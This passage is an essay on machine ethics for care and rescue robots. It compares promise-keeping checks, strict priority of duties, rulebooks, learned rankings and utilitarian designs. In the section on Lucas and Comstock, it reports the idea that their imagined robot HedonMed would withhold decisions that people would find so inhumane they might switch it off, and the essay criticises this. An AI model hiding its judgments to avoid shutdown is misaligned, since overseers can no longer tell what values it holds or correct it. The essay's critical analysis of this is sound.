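A margin protects whatever task the robot is doing, whereas a promise should protect one particular task, even if the robot has not started it yet or leaves it for a while. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study this in *Moral Rebel Agents* with a simulated rescue vehicle. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, but it may meet others on the way. In the paper, a rebel is an agent that departs from its assignment for moral reasons.

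The vehicle moves on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells and a safe haven in one corner. It can carry two victims at a time. A victim whom it has not picked up within 45 time units can no longer be rescued. It considers a detour only for victims within five cells, and an agent that reasons by utility uses this formula:

$$U = 100\,\text{rescued} + 50\,\text{carried} - 100\,\text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

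The five agents may change their plans for different reasons. Each ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, a step into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as breaking a norm. The last column gives the share of assigned victims rescued when hazards took no extra time.

| Agent | Makes detours for other victims | Must avoid hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victims rescued |
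|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Constrained utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It rescued an average of 1.540 victims per run, compared with 1.361 for the constrained utilitarian. With 1,000 runs per agent, the differences in assigned rescues are too large to be explained by chance. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral rebellion that neither utility nor constraints provide. They also see the results as evidence that purely utilitarian reasoning has limits.

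### Short foresight or a fault in utility?

The utilitarian agent compares its utility now with its utility just after the next pickup, so it doesn't really maximise the formula. For a victim five steps away on safe ground, the formula adds 50 for carrying and subtracts 5 for time, so the agent makes the detour. If the assigned victim dies ten steps after that pickup, the comparison leaves out the loss of 100. The agent also doesn't compare the detour with what it would achieve by continuing its current task.

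An agent that compared whole missions by the same formula could never score lower than the dutiful agent, because it could copy the dutiful agent's route whenever that route scored higher. The constrained utilitarian does seem to score lower. Turning a death into a rescue is worth 200 points, so the 0.179 extra victims the dutiful agent rescues are worth about 36 points per run, before counting any difference in time. Longer foresight could correct this failure of planning without adding any duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, for example, would count the later death, although discounting would slightly reduce its weight. Winfield's robot also had limited foresight. Dennis and colleagues point out that their version simulates one action at a time, so it cannot foresee that an action will leave it with only bad options.

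But longer foresight would not make the agent keep its promise, because the formula gives the assigned victim no special value. If the agent can save only the assigned victim or one other, both choices score the same apart from time and hazards, so it would break its promise if reaching the other victim took a few fewer steps. The utilitarian agent's low rate of assigned rescues therefore has two causes, its short foresight and the lack of a term for the promise, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

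It also doesn't isolate the effect of the dutiful agent's check. That agent may make only one extra rescue per mission, while the constrained utilitarian has no such limit. The vehicle holds two people, so one detour leaves a place for the assigned victim, but a second fills the vehicle. The limit alone might have prevented many of the constrained utilitarian's failures. Testing this would require running an agent with the limit but without the check.

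The results for hazards need a similar correction, because the amoral agent takes the shortest path even when hazards make it slower. This is why it rescued only 72.6% of assigned victims when hazards took extra time, while the deontic agent rescued 81.3%. An agent without the norm could have used every route that the deontic agent used if it had looked for the fastest path.

When hazards took no extra time, avoiding them lowered the share of assigned victims rescued by 19 percentage points. Most of the victims lost this way were probably lying inside a hazard zone. The five zones cover 80 of the 400 cells, or 20%, and slightly less when they overlap. Distance is an unlikely cause, because no two cells are more than 38 steps apart and the limit is 45. The constrained utilitarian's result also fits this explanation. If detours leave 63.3% of assigned victims rescued and hazards put 18.9% of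 victims out of reach, the expected rate is about 51%, and the actual rate was 50.7%.

In the simulation, hazards harm neither the vehicle nor the victims, so complying with the norm brings the agents these losses and no benefit. A real fire might destroy the vehicle, which could then save no one else. Whether the norm is worth losing 19 points depends on that risk, which the experiment leaves out.

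### Two ways to represent a promise

A designer can include the promise in the sum as a fixed deduction, like the 200 points in the example based on Ross. Here the agent would lose an extra amount, *K*, if the assigned victim died. If the agent looks far enough ahead to count that death, saving one other person instead gains nothing and loses *K*, so it keeps its promise. Saving two others instead gains 200 and loses *K*, so with *K* at 300 the agent would still save the assigned victim. It would break the promise to save three others, which gains 400. If the agent looks only as far as the next pickup, even a *K* of a million would usually change nothing, because its sum doesn't include the death.

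The dutiful agent's check does not need *K*. It looks ahead only to see whether the assigned rescue is still possible, which makes up for short foresight about the promise. It also stops a series of small detours, each worthwhile on its own, from using up the time needed for that rescue. But the agent must put the promise ahead of any number of other victims a detour could save. It must refuse a detour that would save two people if it would then reach its assigned victim a moment too late.

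The two methods also handle risk differently. Suppose a detour would save another victim but reduce the chance of saving the assigned one from 100% to 90%. With *K* at 300, the detour adds 200 to the sum and subtracts an expected loss of 0.1 × (200 + 300) = 50, so the agent makes the detour. A check needs a cut-off, such as a 95% chance of success, which the designer still has to choose.

The check in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' version has another flaw. It allows a detour only if the assigned rescue would still succeed afterwards. If the assigned victim is already beyond saving, the check rejects every detour, and the robot would drive past people it could help. The robot should instead refuse a detour only if the detour itself would make the assigned rescue impossible.

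The check suits the rescue simulation because lives are at stake in both the promised task and the new one. In the care home, a robot that had promised to bring the book by four o'clock would refuse to fetch a nurse if doing so made the book late. The designer could apply the check only to tasks that matter no more than the promise. The robot would then still refuse a chat or an early recharge that made the book late, but it could help a resident who had collapsed.

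## Duties that no total may outweigh

Suppose the nurse is at the far end of the building, and the care robot has time either to find her or to deliver two promised books. Finding the nurse scores 5 and each book scores 4, so the robot delivers the books, for a total of 8, and leaves the resident in distress. Scoring the neglect of the resident as −2 on harm takes 8 points off the total for the books, but delivering four books would still score higher than finding the nurse. Raising the weight on harm only increases the number of books needed to outweigh the resident's distress.

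Many people would say that no number of books should be enough. A designer who agrees can add constraints or give some duties strict priority over others.

### Constraints and strict priority

A constraint could rule out every task that leaves a distressed resident without help, no matter how many books are waiting. Wilson's medication robot and some of the simulated rescue agents have such constraints.

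Constraints can leave the robot with no permissible action. Suppose a second constraint forbids it to pass on what a resident has said in confidence, and a resident in distress begs it not to tell anyone. Fetching the nurse would break the second constraint, and doing anything else would break the first. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes the same risk for any robot whose designer allows no violations. Dargasz also describes a duty that constraints cannot enforce. If someone is stuck in the water but will not drown, a robot ought to pull them out eventually, but there is no moment at which its failure to have done so breaks a rule.

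Strict priority ranks the duties and compares tasks as a dictionary orders words. The robot looks at the highest duty first, and a lower duty counts only when all the higher ones are tied. Suppose the designer ranks the care robot's duties in the order harm, promises, wishes, good, working order:

| | Prevent harm | Keep promises | Respect wishes | Do good | Working order | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
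| *Weight* | *625* | *125* | *25* | *5* | *1* | |
| Find the nurse | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1,124 |
| Give the reminder | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 479 |
| Fetch the book | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 154 |
| Recharge | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −123 |

The harm column puts the nurse first and the reminder second. The book and the battery tie on harm, but the book ranks ahead of the battery because it scores higher on promises. Two hundred books would still score 0 on harm, so the nurse would stay ahead of them. But the reminder has moved ahead of the book, which scored four points higher under the original weights. The robot now interrupts a man who has asked to be left alone and only then keeps its promise to the woman, because his pain counts as harm and his wishes rank third.

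### Imitating priority with large weights

The last column of the table gives the same order with a weighted sum. Scores run from −2 to 2, so two tasks can differ by at most 4 points on any duty. A duty therefore decides the comparison if its weight is more than four times the sum of all the lower weights. The top weight of 625 just passes this test, since 4 × (125 + 25 + 5 + 1) = 624.

This works only while the robot compares single tasks. Seven books total 1,078, but eight total 1,232, which is more than the nurse's total. Eight books score 8 on promises, outside the range the designer chose the weights for. If the robot could do up to eight tasks in one plan, two plans could differ by 32 points on a duty. Each weight would then have to be 33 times the next, and the top weight would be 1,185,921. If the number of tasks has no limit, no weights are large enough.

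Large weights also fail when scores are not whole numbers. A harm score of 0.1 adds only 62.5 to a total, half as much as one point on promises. The designer could raise the weight on harm again, but a harm score of 0.001 would cause the same problem. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that when two quantities vary continuously, no utility function can give one strict priority over the other.

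Suppose the amount of harm prevented and the degree to which promises are kept can each take any value from 0 to 1. Then no utility function can always rank preventing more harm first and use promises only to break ties. At every level of harm prevented, keeping the promises fully must have a higher utility than breaking them, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because preventing more harm must always have a higher utility. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of harm. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such function exists.

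A robot can still follow a strict ranking without a utility function by storing the five scores separately and comparing them in order of priority, but risk is harder to handle.

### The costs of strictness

With the original weights, the robot had to be more than 87.5% sure of finding the nurse. Under strict priority, any chance above zero is enough. If $p$ is the chance of finding her, the errand's expected harm score is $2p$, which is more than the book's score of 0 even when $p$ is one in a million. Few carers would accept that rule either. Strict priority also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no gamble between finding the nurse and doing nothing useful is exactly as good as delivering the book. The gamble is better than delivering the book if it includes any chance of finding her, and worse if it includes none.

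The robot may therefore never perform its lower duties. In a home with thirty residents, another walk down the corridor always has some chance of preventing harm, so the robot could patrol all day and never deliver a book. It also wouldn't recharge until its battery was flat, unless it planned far enough ahead to predict that a flat battery would stop it from helping anyone.

The designer might tell the robot to ignore small differences in harm, but this can make its preferences go round in a circle. Suppose it treats two tasks as tied on harm if their scores differ by less than 0.5:

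| | Prevent harm | Keep promises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

A and B tie on harm, so B ranks above A on promises, and C ranks above B in the same way. But A ranks above C because their harm scores differ by 0.8. Rounding each score before comparing it avoids this circular ranking, although two nearly equal scores can then round to different values.

Ranking the duties also doesn't stop the robot from adding up scores within a single duty. Three residents who each need a painkiller have a total harm score of 3, while the resident in distress has a score of 2, so giving the three reminders ranks above calling the nurse. The designer could split harm into severe and mild harm and rank those too. Someone would then have to decide where mild harm ends, and preventing a single severe harm would always rank above preventing harms just short of severe, however many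 people suffered them.

### Thresholds

Some philosophers accept threshold deontology, the view that a duty is binding unless breaking it would prevent something bad enough. Dargasz mentions the standard case for it, in which torturing a terrorist would reveal where he has planted a bomb that will kill thousands. Critics of absolute duties call it fanatical to follow a rule even then.

A threshold could limit the priority of harm. For example, the care robot could give harm strict priority only if a task's expected harm score is at least 1, and otherwise add up the scores with the original weights. The expected harm score for finding the nurse is $2p$, so the errand gets priority once the chance of finding her reaches 50%. At 49% the errand totals 8 × 0.49 − 3 = 0.92 and a single book outranks it, but at 51% no number of books can. The robot could hardly estimate the chance that precisely,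 and it is hard to see why a difference of two percentage points should matter so much.

The designer also has to decide whether to apply the threshold to each person or to the total. If it applies to the total, ten residents who each have a slight ache that scores 0.2 would count as an emergency, because their scores add up to 2. If it applies to each person, the aches never get priority, even if a hundred residents have them.

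Dargasz wants robots to be "morally robust", meaning that significant changes in their behaviour should be proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. Both a threshold and strict priority fail this test. Strict priority puts the jump in behaviour at zero probability, where the robot goes from ignoring an impossible harm to abandoning all else to prevent a barely possible one.

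A designer can avoid both the jump and the unlimited total by counting each further book for less. If each book counts a sixth as much as the one before, any number of books totals less than 4.8, and the nurse stays ahead with 5. This method still uses a single number, but the fifth woman's book adds only about 0.003 to the total, although the robot's promise to her was as serious as its promise to the first woman.

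### Ranked values for a hospital robot

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies strict priority to whole plans. The designer writes each value as a formula in temporal logic, which a plan either satisfies or does not, and sorts the values into ranked levels. To compare two plans, the robot finds the highest level at which they satisfy different values. In one version, the robot prefers the plan that satisfies more values at that level. In the other, it prefers a plan only if that plan satisfies every value its rival does and at least one more.

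If the nurse and the two books are all on one level, the two versions give different results. Under the counting version, the books come first, which is the same fault that adding utility numbers has. Under the other version, the plans are incomparable, since neither satisfies everything that the other does. Putting the nurse on a higher level solves the problem in both versions. Grandi and colleagues make the same point with a robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open. Without ranks, the two choices are equally acceptable under both versions.

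Their main example is a robot that carries blood around a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. A setting called the morality level fixes where these goals stand among the values:

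| Position of the goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values (routine delivery) | Ask | Ask |
| Between the two values (urgent delivery) | Sound the horn | Ask |

At a third setting the goals would outrank safety, and Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling that setting out for this robot.

Oddly, the robot needs a lower morality level to hurry blood to an operation. The patient may die without the blood, so delivering it prevents harm and belongs among the values. If the delivery stays among the goals, the robot will always wait outside the operating theatre, even if the patient is bleeding to death and sounding the horn would only startle the surgeon.

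A robot that ranks its values can always explain why it preferred one plan to another by naming the value or set of values that decided the choice. Comparing two given plans is also fast. Determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but ordinary planning is just as hard. The framework assumes that the result of every action is certain, and it does not suit values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. Grandi and colleagues left tests on robots to future work.

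### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy rank rules that a car can break to different degrees. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for no violation. One rule might measure the severity of a collision and another the number of seconds the car spends over the centre line.

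A rulebook need not rank every rule against every other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher rule. Suppose avoiding collisions with people ranks above staying in lane. Crossing the line for three seconds to avoid a pedestrian does worse on the lane rule but better on the collision rule, so the car should cross. Now suppose the car could avoid a parked van either by crossing the line or by braking hard. If the rulebook does not rank staying in lane against passengers' comfort, the two outcomes are incomparable.

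Leaving some rules unranked lets engineers write down what they agree on and settle the rest later. Ranking two of these rules later can decide an open comparison but cannot reverse one already decided. The same is true of adding a new rule below all the others. Engineers could therefore start with a shared rulebook and add each country's local customs at the bottom. Until they have ranked enough rules, though, the car needs some other way to choose between incomparable outcomes, perhaps a random pick.

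Violation scores also make the lower rules more likely to affect the car's choice. If a rule requires a metre of clearance from cyclists, every route that leaves at least a metre scores 0, and the car can use the lower rules to choose among those routes. A rule that rewarded every extra centimetre would almost never produce a tie, so the lower rules would rarely matter. Below a metre, however, a difference of even one centimetre still outranks all the lower rules.

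### An agent that learns which reason prevails

A designer using ranked values or a rulebook has to write the ranking in advance. Dargasz's agent learns its ranking from corrections and settles conflicts between duties without a common scale. In her simulation, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It could collide with someone crossing the bridge and push them into the river. Someone else may fall in from the far shore and drown unless the robot rescues them. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is in the robot's way.

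The agent represents its reasons as rules with exceptions, following a theory by the philosopher John Horty. One rule says that if a person is in the water, the robot ought to rescue them. Another says that if a person is on the bridge, the robot ought not to push them off. The agent starts with neither rule and learns them as follows:

1. It notes which morally relevant facts hold and which of its rules apply.
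2. If no single action complies with all of those rules, it follows the higher-ranked ones. If it has no ranking for them, it picks at random.
3. If it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" tells it which obligation it neglected and which fact gave rise to that obligation.
4. It adds the missing rule if necessary, and ranks it above the rules on which it has just acted.

Separate neural networks learn how to deliver the package, how to rescue people and which moves would push someone. The last one filters out unsafe moves. The agent still uses numbers to learn each skill, but it has no number for how many pushes a rescue is worth.

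Dargasz trained the rescue and delivery networks for 3,000 episodes each, then had the judge, a program that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them, correct the agent for 100 episodes. In 1,000 test runs the agent always delivered the package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody ended up in the water. It detected 44 conflicts and pushed 44 people off the bridge, following the ranking it had been taught.

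A rival agent did better using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which puts moral and practical rewards on one scale and computes the smallest moral weight that guarantees the most moral behaviour. The agent rescued people in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

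Dargasz replies that the rival had learned too much about one simulation. It even went and waited where a person always fell in. The judge was not supposed to know how long people could stay afloat, and Dargasz thinks it reasonable to put rescue first without that knowledge. She then tested her agent with uncertain outcomes, starting every run in the middle of a conflict. A collision pushed the person off half the time, and a person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

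| Chance of drowning per step | Runs with a successful rescue | People pushed in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 of 1,000 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 of 1,000 | 450 |

If waiting one step is enough to clear the bridge, it would reduce the 761 rescues by about 10%, to 685. The agent therefore pushed 456 people in to gain about 76 rescues. At the higher risk of drowning, it pushed 450 to gain about 124. This is a poor exchange even though being pushed in is not always fatal, since the agent also tries to rescue the people it pushes. Not knowing the drowning time does not justify it either, because a judge who is unsure whether one step matters might prefer to wait. Dargasz concedes that the agent ignores probabilities, and that there may in principle be a threshold at which the ranking should change.

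The ranking is only part of the reason for the pushes. The agent treats the duty to rescue as a duty to take the one move that its rescue network scores highest, which is the fastest, so the duties conflict whenever that move is unsafe. If the duty were instead to reach the person in time, the agent could have satisfied both duties in the original simulation by waiting one step.

Strict priority for moral duties also made both agents inflexible about the delivery. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have dropped off the package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, a detour most people would probably forgive, but both agents took the shorter route.

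The weight the rival needs to imitate strict priority depends on the map and on where the robot starts. The smallest sufficient weight was 0.53 if the robot always began at its usual starting point, but 3.56 if it could begin anywhere, because it might then be one step from delivering the package when it had to turn back for a rescue. Dargasz trained the rival with 3.45, slightly below the guaranteed level. On another map the smallest sufficient weight was 1.95, and it rose to 2.2 when the place where people fell in was moved. On a map of 9 by 9 cells with three bridges and four people, the calculation had not finished after two hours.

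The reason-based agent kept its ranking but lost some of its skills when the map changed. When the dangerous place moved, the agent went to the old location and rescued people in only 99 of 396 runs. Retraining the rescue network fixed this without changing the agent's reasons.

A single correction affects every later case in which the same two reasons conflict. Suppose the care robot delivers a book while a resident has a slight headache, and a judge says it should have dealt with the headache. The robot would then rank relief of pain above promises, even when the pain is slight and the promise is important. Horty's theory also allows rankings that depend on the circumstances, but Dargasz uses fixed ones. Her algorithm adds to the ranking and never removes anything from it, so if a second judge gave the opposite correction, each reason would rank above the other.

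### Enforceable duties first

The philosopher Ava Wright's argument in *Rightful Machines* (2022) implies the reverse of the ranking that Dargasz's judge teaches. Wright starts from Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Not killing people and honouring contracts are duties of right. Helping others is generally a duty of virtue, because people can reasonably disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

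Wright argues that a machine should put duties of right first. People are moral equals, so nobody may impose a private view of ethics on others when their rights are in dispute. Only public laws that everyone could consent to may settle such disputes. A machine that overrode those laws to follow its designers' ethical preferences would impose those preferences on everyone it dealt with.

Wright's argument offers an account of two trolley cases. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and towards one, and about 90% of people say they would. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and about 90% say they would not. For Wright, pushing the man violates a duty of right, while saving the five is only a duty of virtue. The driver has duties of right to both the five and the one, because the law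 already requires her to drive safely. Putting duties of right first therefore doesn't settle her choice, so it seems rational for her to violate fewer people's rights.

On the river bridge, this means the robot must not push one person in to save another, unless it has a legal duty to make the rescue. In the care home, the argument supports fetching the nurse. Wright (2018), in a thesis also titled *Rightful Machines*, notes that parents have a legal duty to feed their own children but not other people's. A care home has similarly taken on responsibility for its residents. The promise to bring a book is probably not a contract, since the woman gives nothing in return, so keeping it is only a duty of virtue.

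The same reasoning gives a much worse answer if the robot is delivering a parcel under contract and passes a stranger who has collapsed in the street. Wright's thesis notes that Anglo-American law has no general duty to rescue, and that only a handful of American states require even an easy rescue. Delivering on time is then a duty of right and helping the stranger a duty of virtue, so by this reasoning the robot should keep going. The thesis also says that saving a drowning child should come before a promise to meet someone for lunch. That promise is not a contract, but it is hard to believe that a contract should reverse the answer.

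Wright could reply that courts might excuse a late parcel in an emergency, or that legislators should create a duty to rescue, as Minnesota has done for people at the scene of an emergency. Both replies seem right, but they make the robot's behaviour depend on how good the local law is, and where the law is bad, the robot would walk past the stranger until the law was changed.

The priority of right also does not settle conflicts between two duties of right, as Wright accepts. For example, one traffic law might require drivers to stop at stop signs, another might forbid them to stop outside military bases, and an official might put a stop sign outside a base. Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that a logic for machines should expose such conflicts so that people can resolve them by qualifying the laws. This is a good way to improve the law, but it will not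 help a care robot decide which of two residents in distress at opposite ends of a corridor to go to first. Wright's fallback is to violate as few rights as possible, which would require the robot to count violations.

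## Whether moral duties fit on a single scale

Counting violated rights, as Wright suggests for hard cases, assumes that one violation is comparable with another. The care robot's weighted sum assumes much more, since it converts harm, promises, wishes and battery charge into one total. A possible defence is that the duties are not separate, because each matters only for its effect on people's welfare.

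### One duty to secure welfare

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) sketches a household robot whose only aim is human well-being. It mops floors, makes tea, cleans the kitchen counter and watches its user for signs of a heart attack or stroke. A wearable monitor sends it the user's vital signs. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, the robot plans with a Markov decision process, but it maximises expected well-being instead of minimising violations.

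Each outcome gets a number between −1,000 for death and +1,000 for ideal vital signs. Cloos says this scale isn't arbitrary because vital-sign values are specific to the species. That may fix the two ends of the scale, but not the points between them. Cloos suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F (40°C). A gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 1,000 = −800. On this scale, the fever is as bad as the gamble, so the robot should accept a treatment for it that kills 89% of patients and fully cures the rest.

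The scale would also leave out much of what the care robot's five duties cover. A late book hardly affects anyone's pulse, so breaking the promise would barely lower the utility number. Cloos plans a second version that measures pleasure and pain with questionnaires, and a third that includes another person's well-being. These changes would allow the robot to count the woman's disappointment, but still not the promise itself.

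In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) defend a similar view on philosophical grounds. They argue that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, even if it is not the best. They call their theory satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It is hedonistic because it treats happiness as the only good, and act utilitarian because it judges each act by its consequences.

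Lucas and Comstock's imagined robot, HedonMed, follows the philosopher R. M. Hare's division of moral thinking into two levels. When HedonMed lacks time or information, it uses everyday rules, such as keeping promises. But it keeps calculating, and replaces the rule's answer once it has a better one. At first it would make much the same decisions as the Andersons' EthEl. Later the two might diverge, because HedonMed would override a patient's wishes on the rare occasions when her welfare required it, while Lucas and Comstock think EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision. A patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds would be the obvious test, but they leave aside how far a machine should follow a patient's religious views.

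Lucas and Comstock's standard for "good enough" is hard to apply. An act is adequate if it makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. If the care robot compares each errand with doing nothing, finding the nurse passes, but so does bringing the book, since the resident would have been in distress anyway. HedonMed may act on any option that passes, so it could bring the book. If the robot instead compares each errand with the best it could have done for each person, both errands fail, because each leaves somebody waiting. Lucas and Comstock conclude that such machines will have only the duty to produce the greatest good. Under that duty, the robot would presumably find the nurse, but it would no longer be satisficing.

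Lucas and Comstock write that HedonMed would also have a decisive reason to withhold a decision if it knew that people would find the decision so inhumane that they would switch the machine off. They see this as a way of keeping the machine acceptable to doctors. But it is worrying, because doctors could not then tell whether the machine shared their values or was withholding decisions until they accepted its values.

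Many people object that nobody can put numbers on honesty or loyalty. Lucas and Comstock answer that any machine ethics has to do so, including one based on Ross, and that it may be no harder than rating one's pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor. But this comparison doesn't give them all they need, because a patient's ratings rank her own pains without showing whether her 6 is as bad as someone else's 6. A robot needs ratings that are comparable between people before it can add up their welfare.

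### The dispute over "needed exceptions"

The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it "allows for needed exceptions", such as breaking a promise to help an accident victim. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. People do make such exceptions, but a moral theory is supposed to settle whether they are justified. Calling them "needed" in advance favours whichever theory agrees with everyday judgment.

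A follower of Ross could answer that ethics has no evidence other than our moral convictions. Ross compares the convictions of thoughtful people to the observations on which a science rests. Some turn out to be mistaken, but he thinks we should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, not merely because a theory contradicts it. He says he has tried to believe that promises matter only for the good they do, and cannot.

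Lucas and Comstock rely on convictions too. They assume that happiness is the only good, and they ask where a moral theory could begin if not with considered judgments. They also defend their theory on the grounds that it gives intuitively correct answers in familiar cases. If agreement with intuition supports their theory, it can also support Ross's.

Ross's reply does not defend every exception, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he allowed that some strongly felt moral repulsions might be relics of forgotten taboos. The charge of begging the question therefore seems fair until someone defends the particular exceptions. But the charge does not support the claim that there is only one duty, which needs its own defence.

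Promises are the hardest case for that claim. Lucas and Comstock explain moral rules as practices that societies evolved because they build trust and help people cooperate. Ross imagines two men dying with nobody else present, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it cannot affect anyone's future trust, yet Ross thinks the duty remains. A care robot could face a similar case if it had promised a dying resident that it would destroy her diary and nobody else knew about the promise. Lucas and Comstock could say that the urge to keep such a promise comes from a habit that is usually useful but serves no purpose here. Most people would probably still want the robot to destroy the diary.

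### Ross's objection to a formula

Ross himself seems to describe a sum at one point, when he writes that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He also assumes that goodness is a quantity, though people cannot measure it exactly. But he denies that general rules can fix how much each duty counts. Beyond noting that some duties usually weigh more, he offers only Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception."

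Ross compares judging an act to judging a poem. A critic can list a poem's beauties and defects but cannot deduce from the list how beautiful the whole poem is. A promise to bring a book might count for little on most days and a great deal on the day of a funeral. Fixed weights cannot reflect a change like this unless the designer builds it into the scores. Ross thinks every act affects countless people, so the designer could never list everything that might matter.

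Ross's objection still allows someone to assign a total in each case, provided they judge the case first. It also applies to some of his utilitarian opponents. Those who value both knowledge and pleasure have no formula for weighing them against each other, and can only offer an opinion about which is the greater good. Lucas and Comstock avoid this problem by valuing only happiness, but Ross thinks an act's effects on people's pleasure are too varied for hedonism to provide a usable test.

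### Options that are neither better nor equal

Ross assumes that in each case one duty outweighs the others, even if nobody can be certain which. Other philosophers doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

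In the care robot's table the book leads the reminder by 4 to 0. Suppose, however, that experienced carers cannot put either task first. A gentler reminder, given during a pause in the man's conversation, would annoy him a little less. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reminder is neither better nor worse than the book.
2. The gentler reminder is better than the original reminder.
3. The gentler reminder is not better than the book.
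4. If the original reminder and the book were equally good, the gentler reminder would be better than the book. So they are not equally good.

Utilities require a complete ranking, so they cannot represent judgments that leave some options unranked. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that numbers cannot show even the order of such options, let alone the distance between them.

The argument depends on the first and third steps. The evidence for both is that carers cannot rank the tasks, but there are several other explanations for that.

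### Unknown, vague or on a par

Perhaps one task is better and the carers don't know which. Suppose the book's total is 4 and the reminder's true total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The reminder then has a 50% chance of being better. Speaking gently adds 0.1 to its total but raises that chance to only 51.25%, which would explain why the carers still hesitate. A robot that maximises the expected total should nevertheless choose the gentler reminder, because its expected total is 4.1 and the book's is 4.

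When a robot in a care home cannot rank two tasks, it often lacks information, and it can ask whether the man's pain has got worse or whether the woman can wait. But sometimes people cannot rank two options even when they have no questions left to ask.

The philosopher John Broome thinks that such comparisons are vague. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. "Better" may have similar borderline cases. A designer can represent this vagueness with a range of acceptable weights. Suppose the acceptable weights are 4 to 8 for harm, 1 to 2 for wishes and for promises, and still 1 for the other two duties. The gentler reminder scores −0.5 on wishes instead of −1.

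| Weights on harm, wishes and promises | Reminder | Gentler reminder | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 2 |

The book ranks above both reminders under the first set of weights and below both under the second. The small improvement doesn't change either result, although the gentler reminder ranks above the original under any acceptable weights.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparable options. Suppose the reminder and the book are incomparable, and the robot improves the reminder until it is clearly better. Along the way there should be a vague zone, where it is false that the book is better but unclear whether the reminder is. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", the reminder is then better, which would eliminate the vague zone. He thinks vagueness is undeniable, so he rejects incomparability. But other philosophers have found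 many counterexamples to the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a formal model that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

The dispute affects what a designer may claim for a set of weights. If the comparison between tasks is vague, picking one set of weights is like defining old age as 65 and over, which is somewhat arbitrary but often useful. If the tasks are incomparable, the designer is using the weights to represent a ranking that does not exist.

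*The possibility of parity (Chang, 2002)* proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang reserves the word "incomparable" for options between which none of the four holds. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, though they hardly seem equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks so small a difference cannot make Mozart comparable with one sculptor but incomparable with the next. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, and since neither is more creative and they are not equal, they are on a par.

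Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must also be a heap. The objection is serious because small steps can add up to a change even when no single step seems to cause it.

A designer might try to represent parity by giving each task a range of totals instead of a single number. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that this cannot work. Ranges can also hide which task is better. If the reminder gets 0 to 8 and the gentler reminder 0.1 to 8.1, the ranges overlap almost completely, and a robot that compared only the ranges would miss that the gentler reminder is better. Comparing the tasks under each acceptable set of weights avoids this mistake.

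### Acting on an incomplete ranking

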